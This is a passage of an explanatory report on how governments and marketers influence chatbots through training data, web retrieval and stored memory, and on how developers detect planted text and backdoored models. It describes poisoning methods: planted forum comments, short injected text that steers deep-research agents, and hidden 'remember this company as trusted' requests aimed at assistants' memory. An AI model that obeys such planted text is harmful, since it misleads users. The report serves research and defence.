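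| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | Three well-known and ten narrow claims | 5% |
| Demos, July 2026 | Stories from one Russian front organization | 16.6% |
| GDI, October 2026 (Claude) | Claims without mainstream coverage | about 20% |
| GDI, October 2026 (Mistral) | Claims without mainstream coverage | about 34% |

The audits differ too much to show whether chatbots are improving, but the choice of questions clearly affects their results. When NewsGuard and NPR asked chatbots and search engines about 30 recent Chinese, Iranian and Russian falsehoods, the chatbots did "surprisingly well", according to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). Despite the German Pravda site's large output, NDR's journalists found that chatbots cited the Pravda network for only two of 30 queries.

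GDI also tested blocking 191 sites from Claude's searches. Those sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 answers without the block, and for only one with it. Yet a similar number of answers agreed with the false claim, 10 in one condition and 13 in the other. The test was too small to rule out a benefit from blocking, but it suggests that the claims can reach a chatbot through other pages.

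Reliable publishers create some of the gaps that state media fill. *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026), from the Washington think tank FDD, reports that state-aligned media appeared among the sources in 57% of answers about Gaza, Ukraine and Taiwan. Al Jazeera accounted for most of these appearances. FDD counts it as state-aligned because of its Qatari funding and ownership, a classification that many journalists would dispute. Citing an outlet doesn't mean that the chatbot adopted its view. But FDD convincingly explains the pattern by access, since state media are free to read while leading Western newspapers charge readers or block AI systems. FDD cites a finding that 71% of major news sites block AI tools that retrieve pages for answers.

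### Israel's contracts

Firms that do publicity work in the United States for foreign governments must file their contracts with the Justice Department. These filings show unusually clearly how one government tried to influence chatbots.

Sludge (2025) reported that in September 2025, Clock Tower X, a firm run by Donald Trump's former campaign manager Brad Parscale, registered a $6 million contract that ran to the end of the year. The client was the State of Israel, through the advertising group Havas. Much of the work was ordinary publicity aimed at young Americans, but Responsible Statecraft found a clause promising "websites and content to deliver GPT framing results on GPT conversations".

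Clock Tower X later set up at least 11 websites with names such as Paxpoint and Justorium, according to the Washington Examiner's *Israel funds front websites*. The sites appear to belong to separate organizations, though each has a notice saying that the firm runs it for Israel. Parscale confirmed that he wanted to influence chatbots and said he was correcting false claims. The newspaper could not get ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude to cite any of the sites.

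The contract later grew to $46.5 million. The OECD's *Israel Funds AI Chatbot Manipulation Campaign to Influence Gaza War Narratives* (2026), another AI-written entry in its incident monitor, treats the whole sum as spending on a chatbot campaign. But a filing by Clock Tower X (2026) lists payments of $4.5 million a month from April to October, $31.5 million in all, under the heading "Digital Advertising". Graf and colleagues found that online adverts almost never get into training data, so unless that heading covers other work, most of the money probably has little effect on what models learn.

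In August 2026 another contractor, Piro, began publishing reports as the Hanover Institute for Public Policy. The institute resembles an American think tank but names no researchers, and it discloses in a small notice that it works for Israel's government advertising agency. Its reports have footnotes, statistics and a neutral tone. Many of the titles are questions that someone might type into a chatbot, such as whether Israel is deliberately starving Gaza. The Hanover Institute's *Do Large Language Models Have Racial Bias?* (2026), one of the documents filed with the Justice Department, warns readers about bias in chatbots.

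The Guardian counted 124 reports totalling more than 560,000 words in nine days, according to Gizmodo's *Israel Seeds Internet With Articles From Opaque Group to Influence AI Chatbots*. That is more text than shifted small models' brand preferences in Graf and colleagues' experiments, but far more people write about Gaza than compare Citroën with Renault. Text can reach chatbots faster through retrieval than through training. Politico got ChatGPT and Perplexity to cite the institute within weeks, Madhyamam reported.

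Responsible Statecraft's *Israel creates fake think tank in likely attempt to dupe AI chatbots* (2026) makes the stronger claim that Copilot and Gemini had "been successfully trained" on Parscale's websites. It attributes the claim to an investigation by the news site Drop Site but mentions no test with search switched off. Without such a test, it is more likely that the chatbots retrieved the websites through search than that they were trained on them.

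### Chinese state text in training data

The best evidence that governments affect what models learn in training comes from research on ordinary state media. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports six studies, five of them about China.

Researchers collected 530,694 newspaper articles that followed government scripts and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political ideas. They then searched for the same wording in the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training dataset made from Common Crawl. They scored the overlap between two documents' five-word sequences from 0 to 1 and counted 0.2 or more as a match. For two documents of equal length without repetition, a score of 0.2 means they share one sequence in five.

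About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the Chinese text, matched state text. That is 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia's own site, but the comparison overstates the gap because it counts copies of state text on any site and Wikipedia text only on its own. With copies of Wikipedia text included, state text still had 12 times as many matches. The share matching state text was much higher among documents about politics, reaching 24% for one of the political terms checked, and was close to the average among documents about football or the weather.

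Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites. The rest had spread across the Chinese web, so a developer who excluded the known sites would still leave most of the material in.

The second study tested what commercial models had memorized. The researchers gave each model the first ten words of each of 1,000 20-word phrases typical of the state texts. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases nearly word for word, at least as often as they completed common phrases from other Chinese web pages. Models mostly memorize text that appears many times in their training data, so the state's phrases probably appeared there repeatedly.

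### Does the text change the answers?

The third study is the only one that directly tests whether training on state media changes a model. Waight and colleagues continued pretraining Llama 2, an open 13-billion-parameter model from Meta whose original training data included very little Chinese text. They trained one copy on scripted news, another on unscripted state-controlled news about similar subjects, and another on other Chinese web pages. They then gave all the copies the same post-training in English.

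The researchers asked each copy 144 questions about China and had GPT-4o judge whether its answer was more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's. A score of 50% would mean no change. Training on 6,400 scripted articles raised the score to almost 80%, and the other two kinds of text raised it by less. When the researchers asked in Chinese whether China was an autocracy, the copy trained on the most scripted news said it was a democracy, while the copy trained on general web pages said it was an autocracy.

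Because the copies differed only in their training text, the text must have caused the difference. The researchers first tested the model after 6,400 articles, so fewer might have been enough. But the model was trained on all of them at the end of its pretraining, with nothing else mixed in, and models tend to retain recent text best. In a commercial developer's training data, the same articles would be scattered among trillions of other tokens. The researchers also used a method that takes less compute and adjusts only a small set of added parameters.

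The effect was strongest in Chinese and carried over most to languages that share some of its characters, such as Japanese. The researchers could therefore look for the same effect in commercial models, whose training they couldn't control, by comparing answers across languages. In the fourth study, they asked GPT-3.5 the same questions in Chinese and English, translated the answers to hide which language each came from, and had nine assistants compare them. The assistants judged the answer to the Chinese-language question more favourable to China's government 75.3% of the time. For questions unrelated to China, the figure was 52.8%, close to the 50% expected by chance.

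Using an AI judge, the researchers found the same pattern in other models, and it was stronger in larger ones (68.8% for Claude Sonnet and 88.2% for the larger Claude Opus). The fifth study got similar results with questions that people had asked ChatGPT or posted on Chinese question-and-answer sites. Half of the political requests that Chinese speakers had sent to ChatGPT were for help with tasks such as school essays and work documents, so slanted answers may end up in the users' own writing.

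These two studies show that changing the language of a question changes the answer, but not that state media are the reason. People who write in Chinese may think better of China than people who write in English, even without government instructions, and a developer's post-training may work less well in Chinese. The experiment on Llama 2 makes state media a plausible cause, and the matches in CulturaX show plenty of state media text to learn from, but neither shows how much of the difference in commercial models comes from state media.

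### Thirty-seven countries

In the sixth study, Waight and colleagues tested whether the pattern extends beyond China. They chose 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their national language, so that one government could plausibly influence most of what people write in it. They asked four models nearly 5,000 questions about these countries' leaders and institutions, in English and in the national language. The less press freedom a country had, the more the answers in its own language tended to favour its government. In the countries with the freest press, answers in the national language were about as favourable as those in English or slightly more critical.

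This is a correlation, and countries with little press freedom differ from the others in many ways. The researchers ruled out the explanation that models are simply more polite about governments in certain languages, because the pattern disappeared when they asked about the United States and China in the same 37 languages. They consider state control of the media the best explanation for all six studies together, but accept that each result could have a more innocent cause. They also think the influence has so far been unintentional.

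The researchers have since repeated three of the studies on newer models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Messing, one of the researchers, reports a correlation of −0.89 between press freedom and favourable answers, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship. Every newer model still gave more favourable answers about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, was strongly favourable in both languages.

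The newer models had also memorized far more state phrases, but some of the increase may come from a change in the instructions. *Memorization Evidence* reports that the researchers told the newer models, but not the older ones, to continue the text without comment. The researchers also excluded questions that a model refused to answer, and *Cross-National Audit* gives refusal rates of 33.6% for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 2.5% for GPT-5.5. The repeat did not include the training experiment, so the causal evidence still comes from Llama 2 and a similar test on Llama 3.1.

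### Why small languages are easier to dominate

Waight and colleagues expect an institution to have the most influence when it produces a lot of text on a subject, words its main ideas consistently, and writes in a language that is rare in training data and that few people outside the country speak.

Rare languages are more vulnerable largely because a government needs fewer documents to make up a given share of their text. The 3.1 million matching documents made up 1.64% of the Chinese text in CulturaX. In a language with 10 million documents, a government could reach the same share with 164,000. The German Pravda site has published that many about every seven months. Even if the number of planted documents matters more than their share, a rare language has fewer independent articles to contradict them, and a censor can remove some of those articles.

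A language spoken in many countries is better protected from propaganda because no single government controls all its publishers. A government that jails journalists in a Spanish-speaking country still competes with newspapers in some 20 other countries, while Turkmenistan's government has much less competition in Turkmen.

Models can be more vulnerable to propaganda in a large language than in a small one. An audit by the Ukrainian initiative Policy Genome put seven questions about Russian disinformation to six models in three languages. DeepSeek's V3 model gave accurate or partly accurate answers to all of them in Ukrainian and English, but supported Russian propaganda in 29% of its Russian answers, or only two of the seven, according to 24 Канал's *Заставляют врать о войне*. Still, there is far more Russian than Ukrainian text online, so who writes the text seems to matter as well as how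 much there is.

The same audit shows that training data doesn't explain every slanted answer. Alice, a chatbot from the Russian company Yandex, backed the Kremlin's account in 86% of its Russian answers but refused to answer 86% of the questions in English. In one recorded case, it wrote that Russian troops were responsible for the massacre in Bucha and then replaced the answer with a refusal. The model could evidently produce the information, and something outside its training data kept it from users.

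Search tools also encounter more data voids in small countries. A journalist at the Estonian newspaper Postimees asked ChatGPT why Aivo Peterson, a pro-Russian activist in Estonia, faced treason charges, and it repeatedly cited the Russian state agency TASS, Centrum.cz reports. Local newspapers are best placed to fill such gaps. Waight and colleagues found signs that public health agencies' vaccine schedules also influence models, especially in languages used mainly in one country, so propagandists aren't the only publishers with this advantage. An Estonian newspaper that blocks AI crawlers probably gives up more influence over what chatbots tell its readers than an English-language newspaper would.

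## Do marketing campaigns change the model or only what it retrieves?

Most of the evidence suggests that marketing campaigns change what a model retrieves rather than the model itself. Many marketers hope to change what models learn in training, as state media seem to have done. Deccan Herald's *Chatbot marketing* cites experts who say it is urgent to get companies' messages into chatbots while the chatbots are "still relatively new and malleable". Critics who accuse brands of poisoning training data also assume that the campaigns change the model.

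### How to tell the routes apart

A planted claim behaves differently depending on whether it is in the model, in the pages that the assistant looks up, or in its stored notes about one user:

| Test | Training | Retrieval | Stored notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| How soon can the claim appear? | When the developer releases a model trained on it, usually months later | Once a search engine has indexed the page, often within a day | In the same user's later conversations |
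| What happens with search off? | It remains | It disappears | It remains, but only in that user's account |
| What happens when the page goes? | It remains in that model | It disappears once the search engine updates, unless other sites have copies | It remains until the user deletes the note |

The easiest test is how soon after publication a claim appears in a model's answers. A claim that appears the next day almost certainly came from search, but one that takes three months could have come from training or search, because a new page may need that long to rank well.

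Testing a model with search switched off is more informative, provided the tester knows how the model would have answered without the campaign. Makosiewicz (2025), in *I Ran an AI Misinformation Experiment. Every Marketer Should See the Results*, first asked eight AI products 56 leading questions about an invented maker of luxury paperweights. The company had a website, but no false stories about it existed yet. Perplexity still failed about 40% of the questions, partly by confusing the company with the phone maker Xiaomi. Without this baseline, a tester might have attributed some of these errors to a campaign.

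Testers also can't assume that an assistant searches whenever it can. Parikh (2026), in *How Language Models Learn Taste*, gave Claude Opus 5.5 access to web search and asked it to recommend brands in 42 categories, but it never searched. Tannenbaum (2026), in *From Prompt to Recommendation*, found that ChatGPT searched for 18 of 23 commercial requests from real users, but for only 2 of 55 requests for information. Parikh's questions were short and general, which may explain part of the difference between the two studies.

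No published test seems to have removed planted pages and tracked the answers afterwards. The closest is *GEO Experiment*, an account by the marketing agency Seer Interactive. Several directories had copied one bad review from 2018, and chatbots were telling people that the agency's account managers often left. Seer published its staff retention rate, 79.2%, and Perplexity cited the figure the same day. The correction later faded from Perplexity's answers when Perplexity changed its sources. Because the answers changed so quickly, and changed again with the sources, they came from retrieval rather than from a change to the model.

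### An invented champion and an invented deodorant

The BBC's Thomas Germain wrote the hot-dog ranking that chatbots repeated within a day. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, he describes inventing a contest in South Dakota and publishing the results on a personal website with little traffic.

Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider then tried to take the title with an article about a later contest, but the chatbot still named Germain champion. The first article had filled a data void, but by the time Notopoulos published hers, other pages had mentioned the first contest, including the BBC's own article exposing it as a hoax. Germain thinks this competition was the main reason he kept the title.

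Companies use the same method to sell products. Germain mentions a study in which about 44% of ChatGPT's answers to questions about the best product in a category cited a blog post by a company that ranked itself first.

Makosiewicz, who works for the SEO firm Ahrefs, then planted three contradictory stories about the paperweight company. One was a Medium article, presented as an investigation, that debunked some obvious lies and then added new ones. The company's own site published a list of denials. Gemini's earlier answers had questioned whether the company existed, but its new answers included the Medium article's fictitious founder and Portland workshop. Gemini and Perplexity repeated planted claims in 37–39% of their answers, and the two ChatGPT models did so in less than 7%. Claude's answers still stated that the brand did not exist, apparently because it never retrieved the new pages.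 These differences make it hard to generalize about how AI products describe a brand.

As a test, the marketer Deana Burke invented a deodorant called Morrowen, put up a three-page website and published one article about it. After three weeks, ChatGPT listed Morrowen first in all four answers about skin irritation from two common deodorant ingredients, according to it-daily's *Experiment on the AI recommendation shelf*. It didn't mention Morrowen in response to 13 broader queries, or when web search was off.

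The same account reports that Claude and Gemini never named Morrowen. MediaPost's *Phony Deodorant Brand Is Quickly Recommended By AI* (2026) says that other models besides ChatGPT did, so the two reports conflict. By both accounts, ChatGPT almost certainly found Morrowen through search. But after only three weeks, a test with search turned off was almost certain to find nothing, so it doesn't show whether Morrowen would have entered a later model.

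### Google's spam rules

On 15 May 2026, Google added attempts to manipulate AI-generated answers to its definition of search spam, as PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026) reports. The old definition, quoted by Search Engine Land, mentioned only deceiving users and manipulating rankings. The change followed the BBC's investigation, but Google says it only clarified rules it already enforced, according to eWeek's *Google AI Search Manipulation Sparks New Spam Crackdown*.

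Google's rules forbid hidden text, large numbers of pages that offer readers little, and groups of websites set up to hide how much one publisher produces. A thousand seemingly unrelated sites about the Brindle kettle would probably break these rules, even if every page were accurate. Google can rank such sites lower or leave them out of its results.

That should reduce their influence on Google's own AI answers. But the pages stay on the web, so other companies' search tools and Common Crawl can still collect them. According to Mint's *How businesses are manipulating ChatGPT results*, a Google spokesman said the company also filters data for its Gemini models to help prevent large-scale manipulation, but gave no details.

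### Thirteen words on a forum page

Researchers have studied the retrieval route since GEO began. In 2023, the first GEO study, by Aggarwal and others, found that quotations, statistics, citations and an authoritative tone could affect whether a source appeared in an AI-written answer. In 2024, Nestaas and others described preference manipulation attacks, in which the text of a web page biases a model towards the attacker's product. Both teams focused on how a model uses a page it already has, and said less about how it gets the page.

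Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, studied both steps. Deep-research agents are AI systems that run many searches for one question and write a report with sources. An outsider can't predict those searches, but the same Reddit threads and YouTube pages appear repeatedly in the results. The researchers put 176 questions on 11 topics to three open systems, all using OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. For each system and topic, they picked the user-written page that appeared most often and added about 13 words recommending an invented product or business to the search engine's short extract from it. They changed only the copies their own systems received and posted nothing online.

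| System | Altered page retrieved | Report cited it | Report named the invention | Named it when the page was retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 61% | 61% | 31% | 51% |
| STORM | 76% | 55% | 37% | 49% |
| OmniThink | 57% | 34% | 22% | 38% |

The paper's abstract calls the 38–51% range in the last column a citation rate, but its detailed results show that it is the share of reports that named the invention when the page was retrieved. No report named the invention when the page was not retrieved. The researchers never retrained the model, so this clearly demonstrates influence through retrieval alone.

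The results varied widely by subject. When the altered page was retrieved, an invented roadside assistance service appeared in 45–100% of reports, depending on the system, compared with 0–30% for an invented cryptocurrency. For weight-loss supplements, none of the systems retrieved the chosen page. Triedman told 404 Media that a short text is especially convincing to a model when it closely resembles the user's question.

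Planted text could affect reports even when it was a small part of a long page. The researchers added about 130 words to the end of full Reddit threads, and these words made up at most 4% of everything the systems retrieved. The invention still appeared in 30–53% of the reports for which a system had retrieved an altered thread.

After moderators of a supplements forum said that marketers were already trying this, the team used 460 questions adapted from such forums to further test whether planted text could make Co-STORM recommend a compound that doesn't exist. Co-STORM retrieved the text for 99 questions and named the compound in 46 reports, or 10% of the total, which is a high rate when people may use the reports to decide what to inject or swallow.

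The team couldn't test the attack on commercial products without posting false claims on the live web, so it counted the sources they cited instead. User-written pages made up 12.1% of the citations in reports by Google's Gemini Deep Research, but only 0.4% in OpenAI's version (three citations in 176 reports). Other ChatGPT products may behave very differently, since Semrush found that ChatGPT cited Reddit more than any other site. The simulation also left out moderators, who might delete the text before a search engine saw it, and it used a small model that is now old.

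Tannenbaum, who works for a firm that sells GEO services, reports on 34,960 answers from commercial GPT and Gemini models between June and September 2026. When neither a brand nor its website appeared in a model's searches and sources, GPT models mentioned the brand in about 3% of answers and Gemini models in about 4%. When the model cited the brand's website without having searched for the brand by name, the rates were 49% and 58%.

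When Tannenbaum compared repeated runs of the same question, brands were mentioned 40 to 49 percentage points more often in the runs that cited their sites. Famous brands may be more likely both to rank well in search and to be in the model's memory, but what the model learned in training can't easily explain a difference between runs of the same question. Some of the gap may arise because recommending a brand makes the model more likely to cite its website.

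### Hidden requests to remember a brand

Companies have also tried to add themselves to assistants' stored notes. *AI Recommendation Poisoning* (2026), by Microsoft's security researchers, describes web pages with a button that offers to summarize the article with AI. The button opens the reader's own assistant with a prefilled request to summarize the article and remember the company behind the page as a trusted source.

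Over 60 days, the researchers found 50 different requests of this kind, from 31 companies, in links in email traffic. All the companies were real businesses, in fields including health and finance, and one sold security products. The most aggressive requests tried to store whole passages of advertising.

Microsoft counted attempts but didn't measure how many succeeded. It says results varied between assistants and over time, and some previously reported tricks no longer worked on its Copilot assistant. Still, a saved note can mislead anyone who tests for training effects from their own account.

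### Preferences that remain with search off

Models have brand preferences of their own. Parikh asked 102 models, without search, about 42 kinds of product. The models mostly said Nike when asked to name a running shoe brand, but Brooks when asked to recommend one and then pick. The most common answer changed between the two questions in 26 of the 42 categories, typically from a market leader to a brand with a specialist following, such as from Chrome to Firefox or WhatsApp to Signal.

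To find out where this comes from, Parikh examined three open models with published versions from each stage of training. Pretraining linked certain brands with advice. One base model completed a sentence recommending a good web browser with "Firefox" in 13 of 20 attempts, but completed one about a well-known browser with "Chrome" in 10. Training on example conversations mostly left the choice between specialist and well-known brands unchanged. Training on pairs of better and worse answers then moved it by 11 to 24 points towards the specialist brands.

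Those pairs hardly mention brands. Among 260,000 of them used for Olmo 3, Parikh found only three in which the better answer to a request for a recommendation named the brand that models now favour. The same stage also changed choices unrelated to brands. One version of Olmo 3 chose pesto as a sauce 5% of the time before post-training and 67% of the time after this stage. Parikh suspects that the models picked up the preferences of the other AI models that judged the answers, but hasn't established this.

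A brand's fame also affects whether models recommend it. In *Incumbent Advantage* (Chu and Hou, 2026), models had to choose among ten skincare products that differed only in brand name, with one real brand and nine invented ones. The models recommended the real brand in all 670 valid trials. This fits the theory in *Who Owns the AI Recommendation?* (2026) that models recall brands roughly in proportion to how often those brands appear in pretraining text, and recall rare ones poorly.

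An unknown kettle brand is therefore at a severe disadvantage when an assistant answers from memory. Its best chance comes when a user asks a specific question that leads the assistant to search the web, which is how Morrowen succeeded.

### Did campaigns cause these preferences?

Marketing must have contributed in a loose sense, since Nike's advertising helped make the brand famous and people write about famous brands. But none of these studies connects a preference to a campaign aimed at AI. Firefox's admirers have recommended it online for two decades, and their sincere advice could explain Parikh's result without any planted text.

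In the experiments with planted comments, text about Citroën and other brands shifted small base models, so a campaign could work in principle. But post-training removed most of the shift. Parikh's findings suggest that marketers may have the same problem with larger models, because post-training can change brand preferences for reasons that have little to do with what people wrote about the brands.

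At least one person has planted false information with AI training in mind. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström describes inventing a disease, along with a researcher and a university to make it credible, after considering how Common Crawl supplies text to AI developers. A chatbot that describes the disease may still have found it through search rather than learned it in training.

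In a convincing test, a researcher would invent two brands, publish pages about one, keep the other secret, and wait for models whose training data was recent enough to include the pages. If the pages changed the models themselves, those models should recommend the published brand more often than the secret one, even with search off and no stored notes. Older models should treat both brands alike. If the preference remained after the researcher deleted the pages, retrieval would be an unlikely explanation.

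Morrowen and the hot-dog contest are no longer good candidates for this test because many more news articles now mention them, and most of those articles explain the hoax. A future model's weights might encode information about Morrowen only because journalists wrote about the experiment.

### From an answer back into training data

A campaign that works only through retrieval could still affect later models. Suppose a chatbot finds the manufacturer's claim that the Brindle is the quietest kettle and rephrases it, and a blogger pastes the answer into a buying guide. If a crawler saves the guide, deduplication may keep it as a separate document because the wording is new. The claim would then remain even if the manufacturer's page were deleted.

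Marketing content can reach the model more directly through the user conversations that developers train on, because these can include answers that the assistant took from the web, without anyone having to republish them.

The search consultant Lily Ray calls the public version of this cycle the "AI Slop Loop". According to Something Inc., Ray made up an update to Google's search system and described it in a few AI-written blog posts. Within 24 hours, Google's AI Overviews and Perplexity were citing the update as fact. Sites that use such answers to write new articles would add more copies of the false claim.

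The experiments with hot dogs, deodorant, paperweights and Ray's update all stop when a chatbot repeats the claim. They don't measure how often the answer reaches a later training dataset, or whether it then changes a model.

There is some evidence for separate parts of the process. Chinese state text spread far beyond known government and news sites, although ordinary republishing may account for most of that. Parikh found a sign that brand preferences pass from one model to another. GPT-4o had rated the answers used to train the open model Tulu 3, and that stage of training moved Tulu's choices about 8 points towards the brands GPT-4o recommends. The estimate is uncertain, partly because Parikh had to use a newer version of GPT-4o than the one that rated the answers.

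To measure the whole cycle, researchers could follow a distinctive false claim through successive Common Crawl releases, count the reworded copies on unrelated sites, and question later models with web search turned off. Planting a new claim would pollute the web, which Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov considered unethical. Ray's invented update is already circulating, so researchers could trace it instead.

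## Can developers find and remove planted text?

Developers can act against planted text while collecting web pages, while filtering them, and after training a model. Acting early takes far fewer resources, but it means searching billions of pages without knowing what the planted text looks like or whether there is any.

### Protecting files and snapshots

Some defences only ensure that nobody has tampered with data since a trusted person last saw it. The hashes that six image datasets now publish stop anyone from swapping a picture after the datasets' makers collected it, but they also reject pictures that a website has merely resized. A perceptual hash, which tolerates small changes, would keep those pictures, but Carlini and colleagues think it would give little protection because attackers can design a harmful picture to match the original's hash. Neither kind of hash helps if the picture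 was already harmful when the makers collected it.

For Wikipedia, the aim is to give editors time to undo vandalism before it enters a snapshot. Editors took about 2.5 hours on average to catch it. If a program copied the articles in random order over 24 hours, a vandal couldn't predict when it would copy a particular article, and an edit that lasted 2.5 hours would have only about a one-in-ten chance of being copied. On this basis, Carlini and colleagues estimate that random copying would protect 89.5% of articles, unless the vandal keeps restoring the edit. Holding each snapshot for a day is more thorough but requires enough trusted editors, and Wikipedias in smaller languages have fewer.

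Common Crawl has no editors and no trusted original to compare its copies with. Web pages also change completely for innocent reasons, so a large change doesn't prove tampering. Carlini and colleagues suggest that developers could trust a picture and its caption only if the pair appears on many different websites, which would force an attacker to control more sites. The same rule for text could easily accept claims repeated across the Pravda network's roughly 150 sites, and it would reject a programmer's note that is the only record of how some program works.

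### Separating comments from articles

Comments are easier to deal with, because the developer can identify which part of a page a stranger could have written. Graf and colleagues propose that extraction programs remove comments or filter them separately from the article. Few pages have comment sections, so most of the web would be unaffected. Removing comments could still be a serious loss, because users' answers are the useful part of a programming forum.

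A developer could record each page's source and give less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account. By the researchers' figures, such pages make up less than 1% of crawled pages. An attacker could respond by creating accounts or publishing on their own sites.

Graf and colleagues also suggest comparing copies of the same page from successive crawls and treating pages with new comments as riskier. This could reveal a campaign that added similar praise for the Brindle kettle to thousands of old recipes in one month. But on a single page, a planted comment looks like any other new comment. The method also needs an earlier copy of the page, and about a third of the addresses in Common Crawl's August 2026 release were new to the crawler.

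Website owners can stop planted comments before any crawler arrives by requiring accounts, limiting how fast people can post, and removing repetitive messages. WordPress appears on 85% of the pages with comments, so making its default settings safer could protect a large part of the web. Website owners would have more moderation work and less conversation on their sites, while AI developers would get much of the benefit.

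### How a false paragraph passes the filters

Quality filters usually give one score to a whole page. If someone adds a false 37-word comment about kettles to a good 1,500-word blog article on making jam, the comment makes up 2.4% of the words. The Olmo team's scoring program works from an average over all the words on the page, so even a badly written comment would barely lower the score. A fluent one might not lower it at all, because the program measures whether text resembles its good examples, not whether it is true. In Graf and colleagues' test, the page with the comment denying that gravity exists in Australia scored almost 300 times the minimum for its topic.

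Removing duplicates doesn't solve this problem either. When Graf and colleagues added a step that removes duplicate documents, just as many planted comments survived, because they were under different articles and so the pages weren't duplicates. The Olmo team's search for long repeated passages could also miss short or reworded comments.

Companies reveal little about how their filters handle planted text. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 lists duplicate removal and classification among the company's methods for cleaning data, and says the company conducts "due diligence on the training data that we use". That description gives no error rates and doesn't explain what the classifiers detect.

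### Rewriting the pages

Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages before training, mainly to improve quality, and this also removes some planted text. To measure this, Graf and colleagues added four kinds of planted text to pages that had passed all the filters, using more than 250 pages for each kind. They then split the pages into passages of up to 225 words and had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase each passage in the style of Wikipedia.

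| Planted text | Share of pages where it survived |
|---|---|
| Random characters after a trigger | 1.2% |
| A question repeated word for word after a trigger | 1.0% |
| The trigger in a harmful conversation | 6.7% |
| The harmful answer in that conversation | 70.0% |
| A claim that one brand is better than another | 65.3% |

Rewriting is therefore a good defence against backdoors that depend on strange text or exact wording, but not against false claims, which a faithful paraphrase preserves. It could even make them more convincing, since an anonymous commenter's boast may come out in the style of an encyclopedia.

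However, the brand claim kept its question-and-answer form on only 34.3% of pages. In the experiments on small models, planted comments without that form had almost no effect on the largest model after post-training. Rewriting might therefore weaken some belief shifts without deleting the claims, although nobody has trained models on the rewritten pages to check. Rewriting also takes considerable compute, because a language model has to process every passage.

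### A million false alarms

Suppose a developer has a detector that catches every planted document and wrongly flags only 0.1% of clean ones. The developer runs it on a billion documents, of which 250 are planted. It flags all 250, along with about a million clean documents:

250 / (250 + 1,000,000) ≈ 0.025%

Only about one flagged document in 4,000 is planted. When something is this rare, even an accurate test produces mostly false alarms, which statisticians call the base-rate problem. Checking each flagged document for one minute would take eight people about a year. For half of the flagged documents to be planted, the detector could wrongly flag only one clean document in four million. Checking paragraphs instead of whole documents, at 20 paragraphs per document, would produce 20 times as many false alarms, or 20 million.

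This is a serious obstacle to proving that someone has attacked a dataset, but a smaller one to cleaning it. The developer could delete all the flagged documents without reading them and lose only a thousandth of the data. Tice and colleagues removed about 9% of their pretraining data to filter out discussion of AI and still trained a working model. A detector that caught only 90% of the 250 planted documents would leave 25, and in experiments by Souly and colleagues, even 100 failed to plant a backdoor. Attackers could respond by planting ten times as many, but that would cost them more and make the campaign easier to notice.

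Combining detectors has limited benefit because honest text that is unusual in one way is often unusual in others, so detectors tend to flag the same text by mistake. If their mistakes were independent, requiring two detectors to agree would cut the million false alarms to a thousand. *TraceGuard* (2026) describes a filter for captioned pictures that combines several signals. In tests on clean datasets, where every removal is a mistake, the filter still removed some examples.

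Published false-alarm rates can also mislead if the test data differ from real use. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) describes a detector for planted notes in assistants' memories. The researchers first measured its false alarms on sessions in which an attack had failed. When they tested it on ordinary sessions with stored notes, it flagged 52–58% of them, because it was detecting whether an assistant had consulted its memory before sending an email.

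The acceptable false-alarm rate depends on how many documents are checked. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026) describes a detector for pages that an assistant retrieves. With one of the models tested, the detector caught over 90% of attacks, with a false-alarm rate just above 10%. An assistant that checks five pages before answering might tolerate that rate, but on a billion training documents it would produce about 100 million false alarms.

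### Tracing an answer to its source

When the finished model gives a strange answer, investigators can search the training data for the same wording, much as Waight and colleagues searched for Chinese state phrases. This works well for an invented name such as Jones Foods, but a model usually rewords what it has learned. A search for praise of quiet kettles would find thousands of honest reviews, and an indirect attack like the one by Bouaziz and others leaves no matching text.

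Investigators want to know whether the model would have given the same answer without a particular document. The exact test is to retrain the model without it, which is far too expensive to repeat for every suspect document. Researchers can instead estimate a document's influence from how it would have adjusted the model's parameters, but this also takes a lot of computing power, and many documents may each contribute a little to the answer. Hershkovitz describes this forensic work as immature and costly.

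### Scanning a model for backdoors

Investigators can also examine the model without its training data. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that uses three signs of a backdoor:

- Models tend to memorize the text that planted the backdoor. When the scanner prompts a model with the special markers of its chat format, the model often recites fragments of that text, including the trigger.
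- A trigger makes the model concentrate on the trigger itself and largely ignore the rest of the prompt. If the backdoor has a fixed response, the output also becomes much more predictable.
- Part of the trigger, or a garbled version, is often enough to set off the backdoor, so the scanner doesn't need to find the exact phrase.

The scanner collects the recited text, tests short pieces of it for the other signs, and ranks the most likely triggers. It needs no further training and relatively little computing power.

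According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner found 36 of 41 models with fixed-response backdoors and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. Thirteen models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate, because a scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13. The scanner was less reliable when the backdoor made models write insecure code, which varies from one answer to the next.

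Backdoors planted through web pages may also be harder for the scanner to find. Microsoft's researchers added their backdoors by fine-tuning existing models. A few hundred planted pages would be mixed with trillions of tokens, and the model might not memorize them well enough to recite. The scanner's third sign may be weaker too, since near-misses of the trigger activated the backdoor less often as Souly and colleagues continued training on clean data. The scanner requires access to the model's parameters, so OpenAI could use it on GPT-6 Astra but its customers could not. It also isn't designed to find belief shifts, which have no trigger.

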